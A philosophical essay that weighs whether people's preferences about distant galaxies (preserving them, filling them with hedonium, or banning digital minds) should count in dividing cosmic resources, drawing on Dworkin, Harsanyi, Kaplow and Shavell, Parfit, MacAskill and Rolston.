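The economist John Harsanyi originally measured social welfare by people's personal preferences, a term he used more broadly than Dworkin to include concern for family and friends. From these he excluded only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian duties rest on general goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. In his view, a malicious man still belongs to the moral community, but his hostile preferences don't count. By 1988, as Chang reports, Harsanyi agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including kind ones.

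The earlier reasoning doesn't justify Harsanyi in excluding kind preferences. Goodwill towards a man gives others no reason to help him hurt his neighbour, but it does seem to give them some reason to help him benefit his neighbour. For that exclusion, Harsanyi also needs Dworkin's claim that people should not get more because others happen to love them.

A milder policy would count external preferences at a reduced rate. Chang rejects this for hostile preferences, because a large enough majority can overcome any fixed discount. For example, if officials count each hostile preference at a thousandth of its strength, the majority can still get its way by being a thousand times larger.

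Giving extra weight to protected preferences has the same weakness. Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, reconstructs Dworkin's rights as extra weight on certain preferences, such as the wish to speak freely. Suppose the owner of a galaxy has a right of this kind to decide how to use it, and eight billion people each object with a millionth of the strength of his preference. Together their objections are 8,000 times as strong as his preference, so he prevails only if his right multiplies the weight of that preference by more than 8,000.

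Living people may have more to gain from excluding external preferences entirely than these examples suggest. If digital minds come to outnumber humans, and enough of them dislike the human way of life or want somebody else to have the human share, no fixed discount on those preferences will protect humans. Excluding them entirely might, so the prohibitionist's descendants could benefit from the same rule that excludes her preferences today.

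### Filtering the three wishes

Dworkin's 1976 rule excludes nearly all of the three objectors' wishes about the rest of the cosmos, because those wishes concern resources that other people control. But his reasons for the rule apply more strongly to some of these wishes than to others.

Dworkin's case against counting external preferences fits the preservationist badly. If a galaxy stays wild, the people who wanted to settle it lose something, but not because anyone thinks less of them. The preservationist would object whoever the settlers were, and he does not say that their preferences should carry less weight than his. Dworkin can say at most that the preservationist has a rival view of what is valuable. This is the broad form of the logical-space argument, which also counts against Rawls. Baker's narrower filter would still count the preservationist's wish.

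Whether the right to moral independence defeats an objection to hedonium depends largely on who wants the hedonium. A man might want to use his own share to alter his mind until he feels only unbroken, featureless pleasure. If the objector wants to stop him because she finds such a life contemptible, she resembles a neighbour who wants to control what he reads at home, and the right protects him. An impartialist who wants to turn an empty galaxy into hedonium is not planning his own life in this way, so the right protects him less, and his own wish looks external too.

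How the filter treats the prohibitionist's wish depends on her reason for it. If she fears for her own share, her wish to keep it is personal and counts in full. If she fears that digital minds will suffer, the filter excludes her concern as a preference, but officials can still consider the suffering itself. If she believes that creating such minds is wrong, officials may consider her arguments but not the number of people who agree with her. If she regards digital minds as inferior beings whose interests deserve no weight, her case is closest to that of the supporters of segregation in Texas, and even Baker's filter would exclude her wish if those minds have equal moral worth.

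### Night skies, a spreading species and the ascetic

Some wishes, such as the wish for an unaltered night sky, are hard to classify as personal or external. Dworkin did not discuss the night sky, but he did discuss people who don't want to see pornography on the way to the grocer. They may not object to other people reading it and may just care about their surroundings, like someone who enjoys pink sunsets but not pink houses in Belgravia, or who accepts neon lights in Leicester Square but would hate them in the Cotswolds.

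Dworkin suspected that people's motives for restricting pornography are usually mixed. People who dislike pornographic posters often also dislike being reminded of what their neighbours enjoy, and ordinary language for motives is too crude to separate the two feelings. Counting these mixed preferences would give weight to moral condemnation, but ignoring them would be unfair to people who care about their own surroundings. His solution is to permit a restriction if it does no serious damage to the people it restricts, even by their own standards. For example, a city could confine pornography shops to certain districts if customers had to travel no further than people who shop for diamonds or second-hand books.

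A woman who wants to see the stars her grandparents saw has a personal preference by this standard, and satisfying it would barely restrict others. Her preference covers little more than the stars she can see without a telescope, which number only in the thousands. Changes to distant stars would also take a long time to become visible. If settlers set out for a star 1,000 light years away and surrounded it with solar collectors, more than 2,000 years would pass before anyone on Earth saw it dim. For the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, the delay would be more than five million years. If she objects to changes that she will never see, her preference is no longer about her surroundings, and Dworkin's filter excludes it.

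The wish to belong to a species that spreads through the cosmos is harder to classify as personal or external. A man who wants to join the settlers wants an opportunity for himself. A man who plans to stay at home also describes his wish as one about himself, but whether it comes true depends entirely on what other people do. If that description made his preference personal, the filter would remove nothing, because people could describe any external preference the same way. The preservationist could say that he wants to belong to a species that left the galaxies alone, and the prohibitionist that she wants to belong to one that never made digital minds.

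Chang suggests that Dworkin may need to limit the "goods" in a personal preference to a person's own sensory or physical experiences. On that definition, the man who stays at home has an external preference unless he mainly wants the pleasure of following the expedition. But the limit seems too strict for ordinary life, because people want real friendships and true discoveries, not just experiences that feel the same.

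Dworkin's treatment of "parasitic" preferences can also exclude too much. He would exclude a person's wish to have less of something on condition that others have more, because it depends on a moral or political view about other people. Chang's counterexample is an ascetic who lives simply to leave more for everyone else. If officials ignore this wish, they must regard his simple life as a mistake, and they have a reason to push him to consume more. By the same reasoning, they should discourage environmentalists from recycling. Kaplow and Shavell add the case of an opera singer who would not perform for the money alone but performs because she enjoys pleasing an audience. If her enjoyment doesn't count, the performance may not be worth her effort.

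Chang therefore amends the filter. Officials should ignore people's moral views about how others live, but respect the choices people make about their own lives, even when those choices come from moral views. This protects an ascetic's way of life without giving him power over his neighbours' consumption. Similarly, a preservationist may leave his own galaxies wild, and a prohibitionist may ban digital minds from hers. But applying the amendment to galaxies requires first settling which galaxies belong to whom.

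### Citizens, owners and galaxies nobody owns

Dworkin wrote about a government deciding how to treat its own citizens. Regan makes this assumption explicit by taking the basic purpose of government to be satisfying citizens' preferences and setting aside how it should treat noncitizens inside or outside its territory. Distant galaxies have no citizens yet and may never have a common government. The digital minds who might live there can't complain today that anyone has failed to treat them as equals, but they could later if they come to exist under rules that reflect contempt for them.

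Because these resources have no owners yet, someone has to decide who controls them before anyone can tell which preferences are external. The preservationist's wish to keep a hundred galaxies wild is about his own property if he receives them, but external if an impartialist does. The filter therefore can't be used to justify giving the galaxies to the impartialist on the ground that the preservationist's wish is external, because it is external only once the impartialist has them.

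If officials divided the galaxies by personal preferences alone, most people would need only a tiny amount, and few of these preferences would bear on the rest. The main exception among living people would be someone like Forethought's collector of galaxies. A strict filter against external preferences would count his wish in full and ignore everyone who wanted to use the same galaxies to benefit others or to preserve something valuable. The filter would not limit how much he could receive, though Dworkin's concern for equality might still limit him to an equal share.

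Dworkin's argument applies more easily once people have secure shares. Suppose most people find an owner's way of life disgusting, and a later government therefore wants to stop him from using a distant galaxy in a way that harms nobody. His case is much like that of someone who reads pornography at home. Owners could still agree to limit what each does with his share, though the economist Amartya Sen showed that protecting individual choices can conflict with what everyone prefers.

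The original division is more like the choice of a constitution, for which Dworkin allowed an exception. He distinguished utilitarianism as a full theory of justice from a "thin" theory about how people with different political theories should choose a constitution. Under the thin theory, officials could give the Nazi's preference and the utilitarian's equal weight without contradiction, because neither of their political theories would yet be in force. The share compromise resembles the thin theory when its supporters recommend it as a bargain that people with very different values could accept. They then can't use the logical-space argument to exclude the prohibitionist from the negotiations, because the parties haven't yet agreed on the theory that her preference supposedly contradicts.

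## The view that they count like any other preference

Dworkin's filter requires officials to sort people's preferences before adding them up, but a welfarist sees no need to. Suppose a person is well off to the extent that she gets what she wants, and she wants the Andromeda galaxy to stay wild. Then settling Andromeda makes her worse off, just as taking part of her share would. Which loss is greater depends only on how much she cares about each.

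Kaplow and Shavell (1999), in *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, give this view a precise form. Let x be a complete description of a situation, and let U₁ to Uₙ be the well-being of the n individuals in it. Social welfare is then:

W(x) = F(U₁(x), U₂(x), ..., Uₙ(x))

F may be a simple sum, or it may give more weight to people who are worse off, but it normally rises whenever anyone's well-being does. The contents of a distant galaxy are part of x, but they can affect W only through somebody's well-being. If nobody lives in the galaxy or cares about it, its contents don't affect W. If the preservationist cares about it, its contents affect W through his well-being, as his food and shelter do.

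Kaplow and Shavell define well-being broadly enough to include comfort, aesthetic fulfilment, feelings for other people and anything else a person might value. They also count tastes for fairness, such as being upset by harsh sentences or angry when terrible crimes go unpunished. In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2003), they argue that an analyst should not decide what other people should value. An objection to hedonium therefore gets the weight that the objectors themselves place on it, regardless of whether it is correct or concerns a galaxy that belongs to someone else.

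John Harsanyi based a similar view on what he called preference autonomy, the principle that the ultimate test of what is good or bad for someone can only be his own wants and preferences (essay reprinted in Sen and Williams 1982, *Utilitarianism and beyond*). Harsanyi doubted that people want only pleasant feelings. Someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend, and someone who works on a problem mainly wants to solve it. Similarly, the hedonium objector wants there to be no hedonium, and a reassuring feeling would not be a substitute.

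Harsanyi counted only a person's "true" preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. If the hedonium objector wrongly believes that hedonium would feel nothing, her objection may disappear once she learns the truth. Kaplow and Shavell apply a similar correction to a crowd that wants to lynch a suspect and would regret it later. But if the hedonium objector would still object with full information, then under preference autonomy nobody else has the authority to overrule her. Harsanyi himself limited the principle by excluding first malice and later all external preferences.

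He measured the strength of a preference partly by the risks a person would take to satisfy it. For example, someone who risks his life to escape a government that bars him from university must care a great deal about attending. By this measure, a person who would rather toss a coin between policies A and B than accept policy C cares a great deal about the rest of the cosmos.

Welfarists can also argue that ignoring external preferences may produce an outcome that nobody wants. If every member of a preservationist community would give up a hundredth of their own share to keep a nearby galaxy wild, officials who count only personal preferences would still settle the galaxy, because that makes each member richer. Every member would then be less satisfied. This violates the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. Kaplow and Shavell argue that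 any principle that gives weight to something besides well-being will violate Pareto in some possible case.

Chang replies that officials can put unanimity first and apply the filter only when people's preferences conflict. Kaplow and Shavell object that a trivial change can reverse the result of such a rule. If a single member of the community would gain a cent overall from settling the galaxy, preferences conflict, and everyone else's wish to keep it wild counts for nothing. This is a defect in the rule, but it doesn't show how to count the wishes when people disagree, as they will about the galaxies, because impartialists want to use them.

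### The stranger on the train

The welfarist case requires that a person be worse off when her wish about a distant galaxy goes unfulfilled. That is easy to believe if the news makes her miserable, but much harder if she never hears about it.

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three groups, as *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) explains. Hedonists think well-being consists in a positive balance of pleasant over unpleasant experiences. Desire theorists think it consists in getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think it consists in several goods, such as knowledge, love and friendship, and perhaps pleasure and satisfied desires. The argument about Andromeda assumes a very inclusive desire theory.

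Derek Parfit challenged that kind of theory in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and, out of sympathy, strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit's knowledge. If well-being consists in the fulfilment of all of a person's desires, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. Parfit found this implausible and rejected the theory.

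*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* discusses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's example of a desire that doesn't involve sympathy for anyone. Someone wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. If it is, he has what he wants, but it is hard to see how he is better off. A wish about a galaxy that nobody on Earth will visit looks much the same.

Parfit's alternative, the Success Theory, counts only desires about a person's own life. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, calls a theory "restricted" if it counts only some desires and "unrestricted" if it counts them all. Under the Success Theory, settling Andromeda does not make a preservationist worse off if he merely hopes that it will stay wild. If he has campaigned for 40 years to protect it, however, he is worse off, because the failure of his life's work is a fact about his own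 life. The theory therefore gives more weight to the preferences of campaigners than to those of people who care just as much but have done nothing about it. Applying it also requires deciding when a desire is about a person's own life, which is no easier than deciding whether a wish to belong to a spreading species is personal.

### Can an unknown event harm someone?

Some examples suggest that a person's preference can be violated without their ever knowing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) describes a guest who secretly reads a friend's private diary. The friend never finds out, but the guest has still violated her preference. The essay compares such preferences to invisible strings, which other people can break when their owner isn't there. It also describes a grandfather whose dying wish is to leave his fortune to a favourite grandson.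 The only person who hears the wish will receive some of the money if the wish stays secret. The essay's author leans towards thinking that ignoring the wish would be wrong, even apart from the effects on public trust, but is not certain.

The diary belongs to the friend and the fortune to the grandfather, so both cases fit the Success Theory as well as the unrestricted theory. One can also wrong someone without making her life go worse. The examples make it plausible that an unseen event can matter to a person, but they don't show that an event with no connection to her life can harm her.

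*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* objects that the restriction to one's own life is based on a misdiagnosis, because desires about one's own life can be just as irrelevant to well-being, such as a woman's desire that the number of atoms in her own body be prime. It proposes instead that a person benefits only when she wants something and is aware of it at the same time. This handles the cases of the stranger and both versions of the atoms, but it also implies that the guest does the friend no harm by reading her diary.

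Defenders of the unrestricted theory can point out that Parfit's wish was brief. By the time the stranger recovers, Parfit may have forgotten him, whereas the hedonium objector may think about the galaxies every day for decades. *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2017) draws a related distinction between being disposed to pursue something and finding it genuinely appealing. Someone who signs a petition against hedonium because her friends have signed it may want a ban only in the first sense. This distinction would exclude many weak objections to hedonium but keep heartfelt preferences, including those of anyone truly fascinated by prime numbers.

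Another reply starts from what it means to do something for a person's sake. Suppose a benefactor offers the preservationist a choice between an extra century of comfort and a wild galaxy he will never see, and he chooses the galaxy. If the benefactor insists on giving him the comfort because she thinks only comfort is good for him, he can fairly complain that she is ignoring what he wants.

The preservationist's complaint may be justified even if getting his wish about the galaxy would not make him better off. As Chang explains, Sen distinguishes sympathy, where other people's situation affects one's own psychological welfare, from commitment, which rests on moral or political convictions. The preservationist's request expresses a commitment. Someone could still count commitments by ranking outcomes by how far people get what they want, whether or not it benefits them. But this gives up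 an attractive part of the welfarist case, the claim that ignoring the preservationist's wish harms him. It also requires a new explanation of why other people should make sacrifices to fulfil a wish when doing so would benefit nobody.

### The hedonium objector, with and without the news

The table applies these theories to the hedonium objector when someone fills a distant galaxy with hedonium.

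| Theory of well-being | If she knows | If she never knows |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Worse off to the extent that the news distresses her | No worse off |
| Unrestricted desire theory | Worse off, even if she stays calm | Worse off because her wish has still failed |
| Success Theory | Worse off if the news spoils something she wants for her own life, or if stopping hedonium was her life's work | Worse off only if stopping hedonium was her life's work |
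| Desire theory with an awareness requirement | Worse off | No worse off |
| Objective list theory | Worse off if the news costs her a good on the list, such as pleasure | Perhaps slightly worse off, if knowledge is on the list |

Kaplow and Shavell are hard to place in this table. Their definition of well-being covers anything a person values, which fits the unrestricted theory, but their examples are about people who feel upset, angry or better for knowing something. In a note, they say that a view about fairness is part of someone's well-being only if a desire lies behind it, as when she would feel guilty about supporting an unfair institution. Otherwise it is just an opinion on policy or ethics. If well-being depends on feelings in this way, the objector's distress would count under their method, but hedonium she never hears about would not.

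Any theory that requires her to know implies that the firewalls proposed in *Stratified Utopia* would work perfectly, and that a lie would work just as well. Officials could promise to ban hedonium, permit it in secret and leave her as well off as if they had kept their word. She would reject this arrangement if anyone described it to her. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes the same point about people who want to reduce poverty or suffering. They want the world itself to change, and would still want this if they could fool themselves into thinking it had.

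News from other galaxies takes so long to arrive that the objector is more likely to learn that an agreement permits hedonium than to see any. Under an awareness requirement, where a frustrated preference makes her worse off only if she knows about it, the agreement can still frustrate her wish that nobody allow hedonium. Her wish that none exist has not yet been frustrated in a way that makes her worse off, and it never will be if she dies before anyone makes any.

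The theory of well-being also affects how much the hedonium counts. A hedonist counts all of its pleasure, and a galaxy of hedonium would easily outweigh the distress of eight billion people. On a desire theory, the objector's wish may count in full while the hedonium counts for nothing, because something built only to feel pleasure may not want anything. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that hedonium might count on a desire theory too. Part of what makes pain bad seems to be an implicit desire for it to stop, so perhaps pleasure also satisfies some basic desire. If it doesn't, the choice between hedonism and a desire theory may decide the dispute over hedonium before anyone adds up preferences.

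### Existence value and multiple counting

Economists face a similar problem when they value places that few people visit. They use existence value, which is what people would pay for something to exist even though they will never use it. Someone in Kansas might pay $10 a year to keep an Alaskan bay clean without ever wanting to go there. If 100 million people would each pay that much, the bay's existence value is $1 billion a year. Economists add these amounts together because one clean bay satisfies everyone who wants it to exist, and the same would be true of one wild galaxy.

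The economist Michael Hanemann, whom Chang quotes, thinks people should decide for themselves what they value. Before the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s, many Catholics ate fish out of religious duty. Hanemann remarks that no economist who estimated the demand for fish proposed leaving out these Catholics. His example makes a good case against ignoring a preference merely because it has a moral source. However, the Catholics were deciding what they themselves ate, while someone who objects to hedonium wants a say in what someone else does with a galaxy.

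Paul Milgrom, another economist, argued in 1993 that cost-benefit analysis should leave out ethical and altruistic values. Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1999 that social evaluations should ignore concern for other people's welfare, because including it means counting that welfare more than once. Ng would still count the happiness people feel when they see others do well, since that is part of their own welfare.

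Suppose Ben would pay $100 for a treatment that costs $150, and his two sisters would each pay $30 to give him a benefit he values at $100. Adding their concern brings the total to $160, so the treatment seems worth its cost. But if the sisters care only about Ben's welfare as he sees it, they should prefer to give him the $150 in cash, which is worth more to him than the treatment. Their concern is a reason to help Ben but no particular reason to choose the treatment, so counting it in the treatment's favour makes his $100 benefit look larger than it is.

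Counting such concern also gives an advantage to people with many friends, like Dworkin's Sarah. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that if everyone cared equally about everyone, most of what was good for any one person would be events in other people's lives. It suggests that this may seem strange only because real people care so much about themselves.

The argument about multiple counting doesn't apply to the preservationist if he wants a lifeless galaxy to stay as it is, because nobody there has welfare that officials could already have counted. His wish enters the total only once. Milgrom's broader proposal might still exclude it as an ethical value, but excluding it for that reason requires a different argument, such as Dworkin's.

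The double-counting objection also mostly doesn't apply to the hedonium objector. She isn't asking for anyone to have more welfare, and if hedonists are right about well-being, she is asking for less. The objection would apply if she wanted the galaxy to hold musicians and mathematicians for their own sake, because a welfarist would already count their good lives. It also applies to the prohibitionist if her reason is that digital minds might suffer. Their suffering would count directly, so officials who added her concern about it would count part of it twice. If she thinks that such minds should not exist, however happy they are, counting her preference doesn't count anyone's welfare twice.

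The argument therefore applies best to benevolent wishes and doesn't apply to many of the others. Under it, a woman's hope that strangers in another galaxy are happy would not count, but another woman's hope that no one lives there would. Anyone who accepts Ng's argument but counts every preference it doesn't exclude must either accept this result or find a separate reason to exclude the second wish.

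### Judging the compromise by the whole cosmos

If preferences about the rest of the cosmos count fully, giving people a generous share no longer guarantees that they will be satisfied. Suppose policy C satisfies everyone's wishes for their own share to 99%, but everyone rejects how the rest is used, so their preferences about it are not satisfied at all. If 70% of people put a twentieth of their total weight on the rest of the cosmos and 30% put half of it there, the first group is about 94% satisfied and the second about 50%, for an average of 81%. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of at least 90% would hold for most people but not for the average.

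If reserves and hybrid goods instead give everyone half of what they want elsewhere, the average rises to about 90%. A welfarist who counts these wishes therefore has a strong reason to care about how the rest is used, even after everyone has a large share. This result favors the preservationist, whose wish a filter would have removed.

But the same method puts the shares themselves at risk. Sen and Williams describe a Mr A who would rather not read a certain book, and wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. The strength of his second wish doesn't seem to make it more important than the first, because what Ms B reads is not his affair. But a welfarist who adds up preferences has to treat it as more important. If enough other people share Mr A's wish, their preferences can together outweigh Ms B's wish to read the book. In the same way, many people's preferences about how a galaxy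 is used could outweigh those of the person who owns it.

Chang recounts a harsher example from Bernard Williams. The majority in a society are so prejudiced against a small minority that they find "even the knowledge of its presence" very disagreeable. Adding up utilities might well favour removing the minority, especially if it is very small. Williams asks whether the majority's unpleasant feelings should count at all.

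The minority could be people who have chosen to live as digital minds, harm nobody, and received their own galaxy under the share compromise. Suppose that living there matters 1,000 times as much to each of them as their removal matters to each person who dislikes them. If eight billion people object, any group of fewer than eight million would still lose its galaxy.

A narrower theory of well-being doesn't avoid this result, because the majority knows about the minority and is upset by it. Hedonists would count those feelings, and so would desire theorists who require awareness. Concealing the minority might take fewer resources than removing it, but the minority's safety would then depend on keeping the secret.

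The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by arguing that such cases are unrealistic. He claimed that no actual Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews was strong enough to outweigh their suffering. He added that ordinary moral principles are meant for everyday use and may mislead people in unusual cases. Chang answers that a large enough number of people can make up for weaker desires. Hare also does not show that people's intuitions about this case are wrong, and they might still condemn it after careful thought. His claim that such cases are unrealistic is even weaker for a cosmic future, because people who can easily copy digital minds could create a majority of a billion to one.

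Kaplow and Shavell suggest that public policy can gradually weaken hateful preferences, so refusing to satisfy them may raise welfare in the long run. This is often good practical advice, but Chang points out that persecution would be just as wrong if the majority could never change. Sen and Williams report that the economist James Mirrlees would ignore some unhappiness about what others do when a person could simply decide not to feel it. That already excludes some preferences, depending on how much control people have over their feelings.

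Welfarists have one other option, because F in the formula for W doesn't have to be a sum. They can give priority to whoever is worst off, so that no number of small annoyances justifies ruining somebody's life. This would protect Williams's minority if removing its members would leave them worse off than anyone in the majority. But a welfarist has to ignore why somebody is badly off. Under an unrestricted desire theory, the worst-off person in a flourishing cosmos might be a prohibitionist who has every comfort and cares about almost nothing except that no digital minds exist. Strict priority for the worst off would then put her wish ahead of the lives of everyone who wants to live as a digital mind.

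## The view that they are moral claims to be judged on their merits

Welfarists ask how much the hedonium objector loses when someone fills a galaxy with hedonium. She might answer that they have misunderstood her. She objects because she thinks such a galaxy would contain little or nothing of value, whether or not anyone minded, and not because she would lose something herself.

Suppose a company invents a harmless pill that makes people like the idea of hedonium. If an objection to hedonium is only a matter of taste, the pill solves the problem, and making eight billion of them would take far fewer resources than a galaxy contains. But if the objection is a moral claim, the pill doesn't address it, because the galaxy would have no more value than before and people would just have stopped noticing. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, raises a similar worry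 that members of future societies could engineer their own preferences until a tragically mediocre world satisfied them.

If objections to hedonium are moral claims, how many people object and how strongly they feel have no weight of their own. A sound argument from one person should count for more than an unsound one from a billion. Still, if many people think carefully about hedonium and independently conclude that it is worthless, that is some evidence that they are right. The evidence is weaker if they all picture grey sludge and have never tried to imagine what being hedonium would feel like.

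### Is pleasure the only good?

Today the main theories of well-being mostly agree about how to help people, because money, education and health are useful on all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the theories' practical implications to diverge with advanced technology. They imagine a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective list theory, that future might lose almost everything of value. If only conscious experience matters, a future of friendship, art and discovery would be a tremendous waste, since the same resources could have run happiness machines.

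The simplest argument against hedonium is that nobody in a galaxy filled with it would act, know anything or love anyone. A hedonist can reply that people have learned to value love and knowledge in a world where both usually bring happiness, so it is hard to tell whether they would value either without it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill quote two writers who might seem to support the hedonist. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy that love brings. Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the happiness he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Both men were probably exaggerating. Russell's example is also weak support for hedonium, because his joy was joy in another person. Dostoevsky's is stronger, since his happiness came from an illness rather than from anything he had done or anyone he loved.

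Even if pleasure is only one good among several, hedonium might be the best use of a galaxy. Suppose a galaxy of hedonium scores 100 for pleasure and 0 for all other goods, while one of digital musicians and mathematicians scores 20 for pleasure and 50 for other goods. The hedonium galaxy is better if the scores add, by 100 to 70, but worse if they multiply, by 0 to 1,000.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may work more like a product of several factors. Someone with health, money and friends who also has severe depression may be much closer to a median life than to the best lives, because one bad factor reduces the value of the others. But multiplication could also greatly lower the value of the objector's own galaxy. If five independent factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03.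 Musicians who were happy and learned but had no freedom might score almost as badly as hedonium.

Strict multiplication also implausibly implies that a mouse's pleasures are worth almost nothing, because a mouse has no achievements and very little knowledge. On a more moderate view, pleasure has some value on its own but is worth much more with love and knowledge. Hedonium would then have some value, and could still be the best use of resources if it produced pleasure efficiently enough, which it might. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the best uses of resources probably achieve far more per unit than almost any others. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The objector therefore has a stronger case if she says that better uses exist than if she says that hedonium is worthless.

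### Does repetition make bliss worth less?

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill offers a different argument against filling the cosmos with hedonium. He compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two people are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, although welfare is higher and more equally distributed in Homogeneity.

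Almost all prominent theories of population ethics accept two principles that together imply he is wrong. If three different people have welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10, the Pareto principle implies that raising all of them to 10 is an improvement, because two gain and nobody loses. The second principle, Anonymity, holds that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each welfare level. Three copies of the best-off person, each at 10, are therefore exactly as good as three different people at 10, and so better than the original three.

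MacAskill avoids this conclusion by applying both principles only to worlds that are equally varied. His first reason is an intuition about a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything anyone has felt so far. He feels it would be a tremendous loss if that moment never happened because the whole cosmos repeated a very slightly better one instead.

He also argues that most people, given an extremely long life, would choose many different wonderful experiences for themselves rather than the single best one repeated, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. Similarly, Michelangelo's original *David* seems worth more than a replica, and the first journey to the South Pole more than the thousandth.

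A hedonist can explain much of this away. MacAskill himself considers two replies: that people value variety because it helps them learn and explore, and that they want to hedge because they don't know what is valuable. He thinks the intuition remains after accounting for both. The comparison with a long life has another weakness, though. Someone who relives one experience forever goes through every repetition, but in a galaxy of hedonium each mind could feel its bliss just once. That bliss would feel no worse if a mind in another galaxy felt the same.

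MacAskill models the value of variety mathematically. He pictures all possible kinds of experience as a dark landscape. A good experience lights up its own spot and the area nearby. Each further experience of the same kind adds less light, and each spot has a maximum brightness. A world's value is its total light from good experiences minus a similar total for bad ones.

In a toy version, x units of welfare at one spot produce x/(x + 1) units of light. If we ignore any spill into neighbouring spots, 99 units of welfare at a single spot produce 0.99 units of light. The same welfare spread evenly over nine spots produces 9 × 11/12, or 8.25, units. Adding more hedonium to the single spot would never bring its light above 1.

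This helps the hedonium objector less than it seems to. MacAskill prefers a version in which value grows almost in proportion to welfare until the number of near-copies becomes enormous. The first hedonium would then be worth about as much as a hedonist thinks, and a cosmos with none would be missing something. An engineer could also get around the objection by making trillions of different kinds of hedonium. Some kinds of experience might still be missing, because creative insight or affection may require complex minds. But the formula counts experiences, so a mind that only seemed to itself to love someone would add the same kind of experience as one that really did.

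The theory also has serious problems. It makes the value of a new experience depend on how many similar ones exist elsewhere, perhaps among aliens whom nobody on Earth will ever meet. If the universe is infinite, every kind of experience may already be fully realized, and then nothing anyone did with the reachable galaxies could add more than an infinitesimal amount of value.

MacAskill finds a problem about suffering the hardest to answer. If repeated suffering also makes the world worse by less and less, then in a world that already contains enough of it, one barely good life of a new kind could justify a vast amount more. A reader of Forethought's newsletter gave an extreme version, in which infinitely many people go from perfect bliss to eternal torment so that one person can eat an M&M. MacAskill replies that any theory that maximises expected value and limits how bad the world can get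 will have similar results. He could let suffering add up without limit, but then a minuscule chance of enough suffering would outweigh a near-certain utopia.

Someone can think that variety matters without accepting this formula, but anyone who wants to devote resources to variety needs some account of how much welfare is worth giving up for it.

### Is a lifeless galaxy valuable?

The preservationist has to defend the stranger claim that a galaxy can be worth leaving alone even if nobody lives there. Most environmental ethics developed to protect living things on Earth. The philosophy article *Awe and Humility*, which Cambridge University Press published online in 2010, warns that an ethics based on features unique to Earth may be inadequate for other planets.

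In *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, Rolston (1986) argued that nature is creative long before there is any life. Matter gathers into stars, which forge the heavier elements, and into planets and moons, each with a history nobody could fully predict. He considered this creativity the principal value in the universe and the source of all other value, and he did not regard Mars as a failed Earth.

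Rolston wanted people to respect places that deserve a proper name for what they are in themselves. He gave further weight to extremes, rich histories, continuing activity, beauty and the power to change how people think. Jupiter's icy moon Callisto, for example, preserves a record of a bombardment four billion years ago. But he didn't want to protect everything. He thought every rock and cloud had some value, but too little to act on. He would let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on the Moon's Mare Imbrium, but not in the crater Tycho, which has more historical interest.

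Distance doesn't weaken this argument, since Rolston saw the same creativity in the formation of galaxies. If he is right, a civilisation that settles other galaxies should keep a great many remarkable places intact. He cared about particular places as well as types, so preserving a few planets of each kind would not be enough.

However, his argument does not justify leaving whole galaxies empty. Rolston valued a rock less than a tree and a tree less than a person, and he suggested that one human brain may contain more working organisation than the entire Andromeda galaxy. By that standard, turning some of Andromeda's ordinary rock into homes for musicians would add far more than it destroyed. His argument gives the preservationist a better case against hedonium, which might do worse than settlement because it could replace a great variety of worlds with one repeated pattern.

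The claim that whatever produces value must itself be valuable is also doubtful. Stars made the carbon in human bodies, but that shows only that those stars were useful. A star whose planets never produce life hasn't been useful even in that way. Rolston replies that people should learn to appreciate such places for what they are. Someone who has tried and still sees no value in them has no further reason to agree with him.

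Other defences of nature depend more on the value of life. *Greening the Universe* places value on every instance of life and evolution, and on nature's creative force. It also suggests that sentience or consciousness may exist throughout nature. If stars and rocks had experiences, settlers would have to consider their welfare. If they don't, valuing life seems to be a reason to bring life to a dead galaxy.

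The word "wilderness" may also carry assumptions from Earth. According to *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025), several proposals to protect other planets use the US Wilderness Act or the Antarctic Treaty as precedents, and one calls the Solar System "our last great wilderness". Wild places on Earth became precious partly because so few remained. Almost every galaxy is still wild, so scarcity could justify large reserves later but gives little reason to leave nearly all galaxies alone.

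### Would the one-eighth rule apply to galaxies?

Elvis and Milligan propose using at most one-eighth of the Solar System. Their rule rests on a duty to future people, although it looks like an argument for wilderness. They define wilderness simply as places that people may visit and study but not use as a resource.

Elvis and Milligan's arithmetic shows why a larger supply doesn't help much while growth is exponential. At 3.5% a year, an economy grows about 31-fold in a century. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may hold ten times the resources of the asteroid belt, but that would allow only a little more than three further doublings, or about 60 years of growth. The much more distant Oort Cloud might add another 80 years. After that, they expect nothing more to be within practical reach, because they treat the Solar System as closed.

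The share compromise assumes that people or their machines can reach other galaxies, so that premise no longer holds. Exponential growth couldn't continue on that scale either. Going from the resources of one star to those of 10²⁰ stars takes about 66 doublings, or roughly 1,300 years at 20 years each, and even light would take far longer than that to reach Andromeda.

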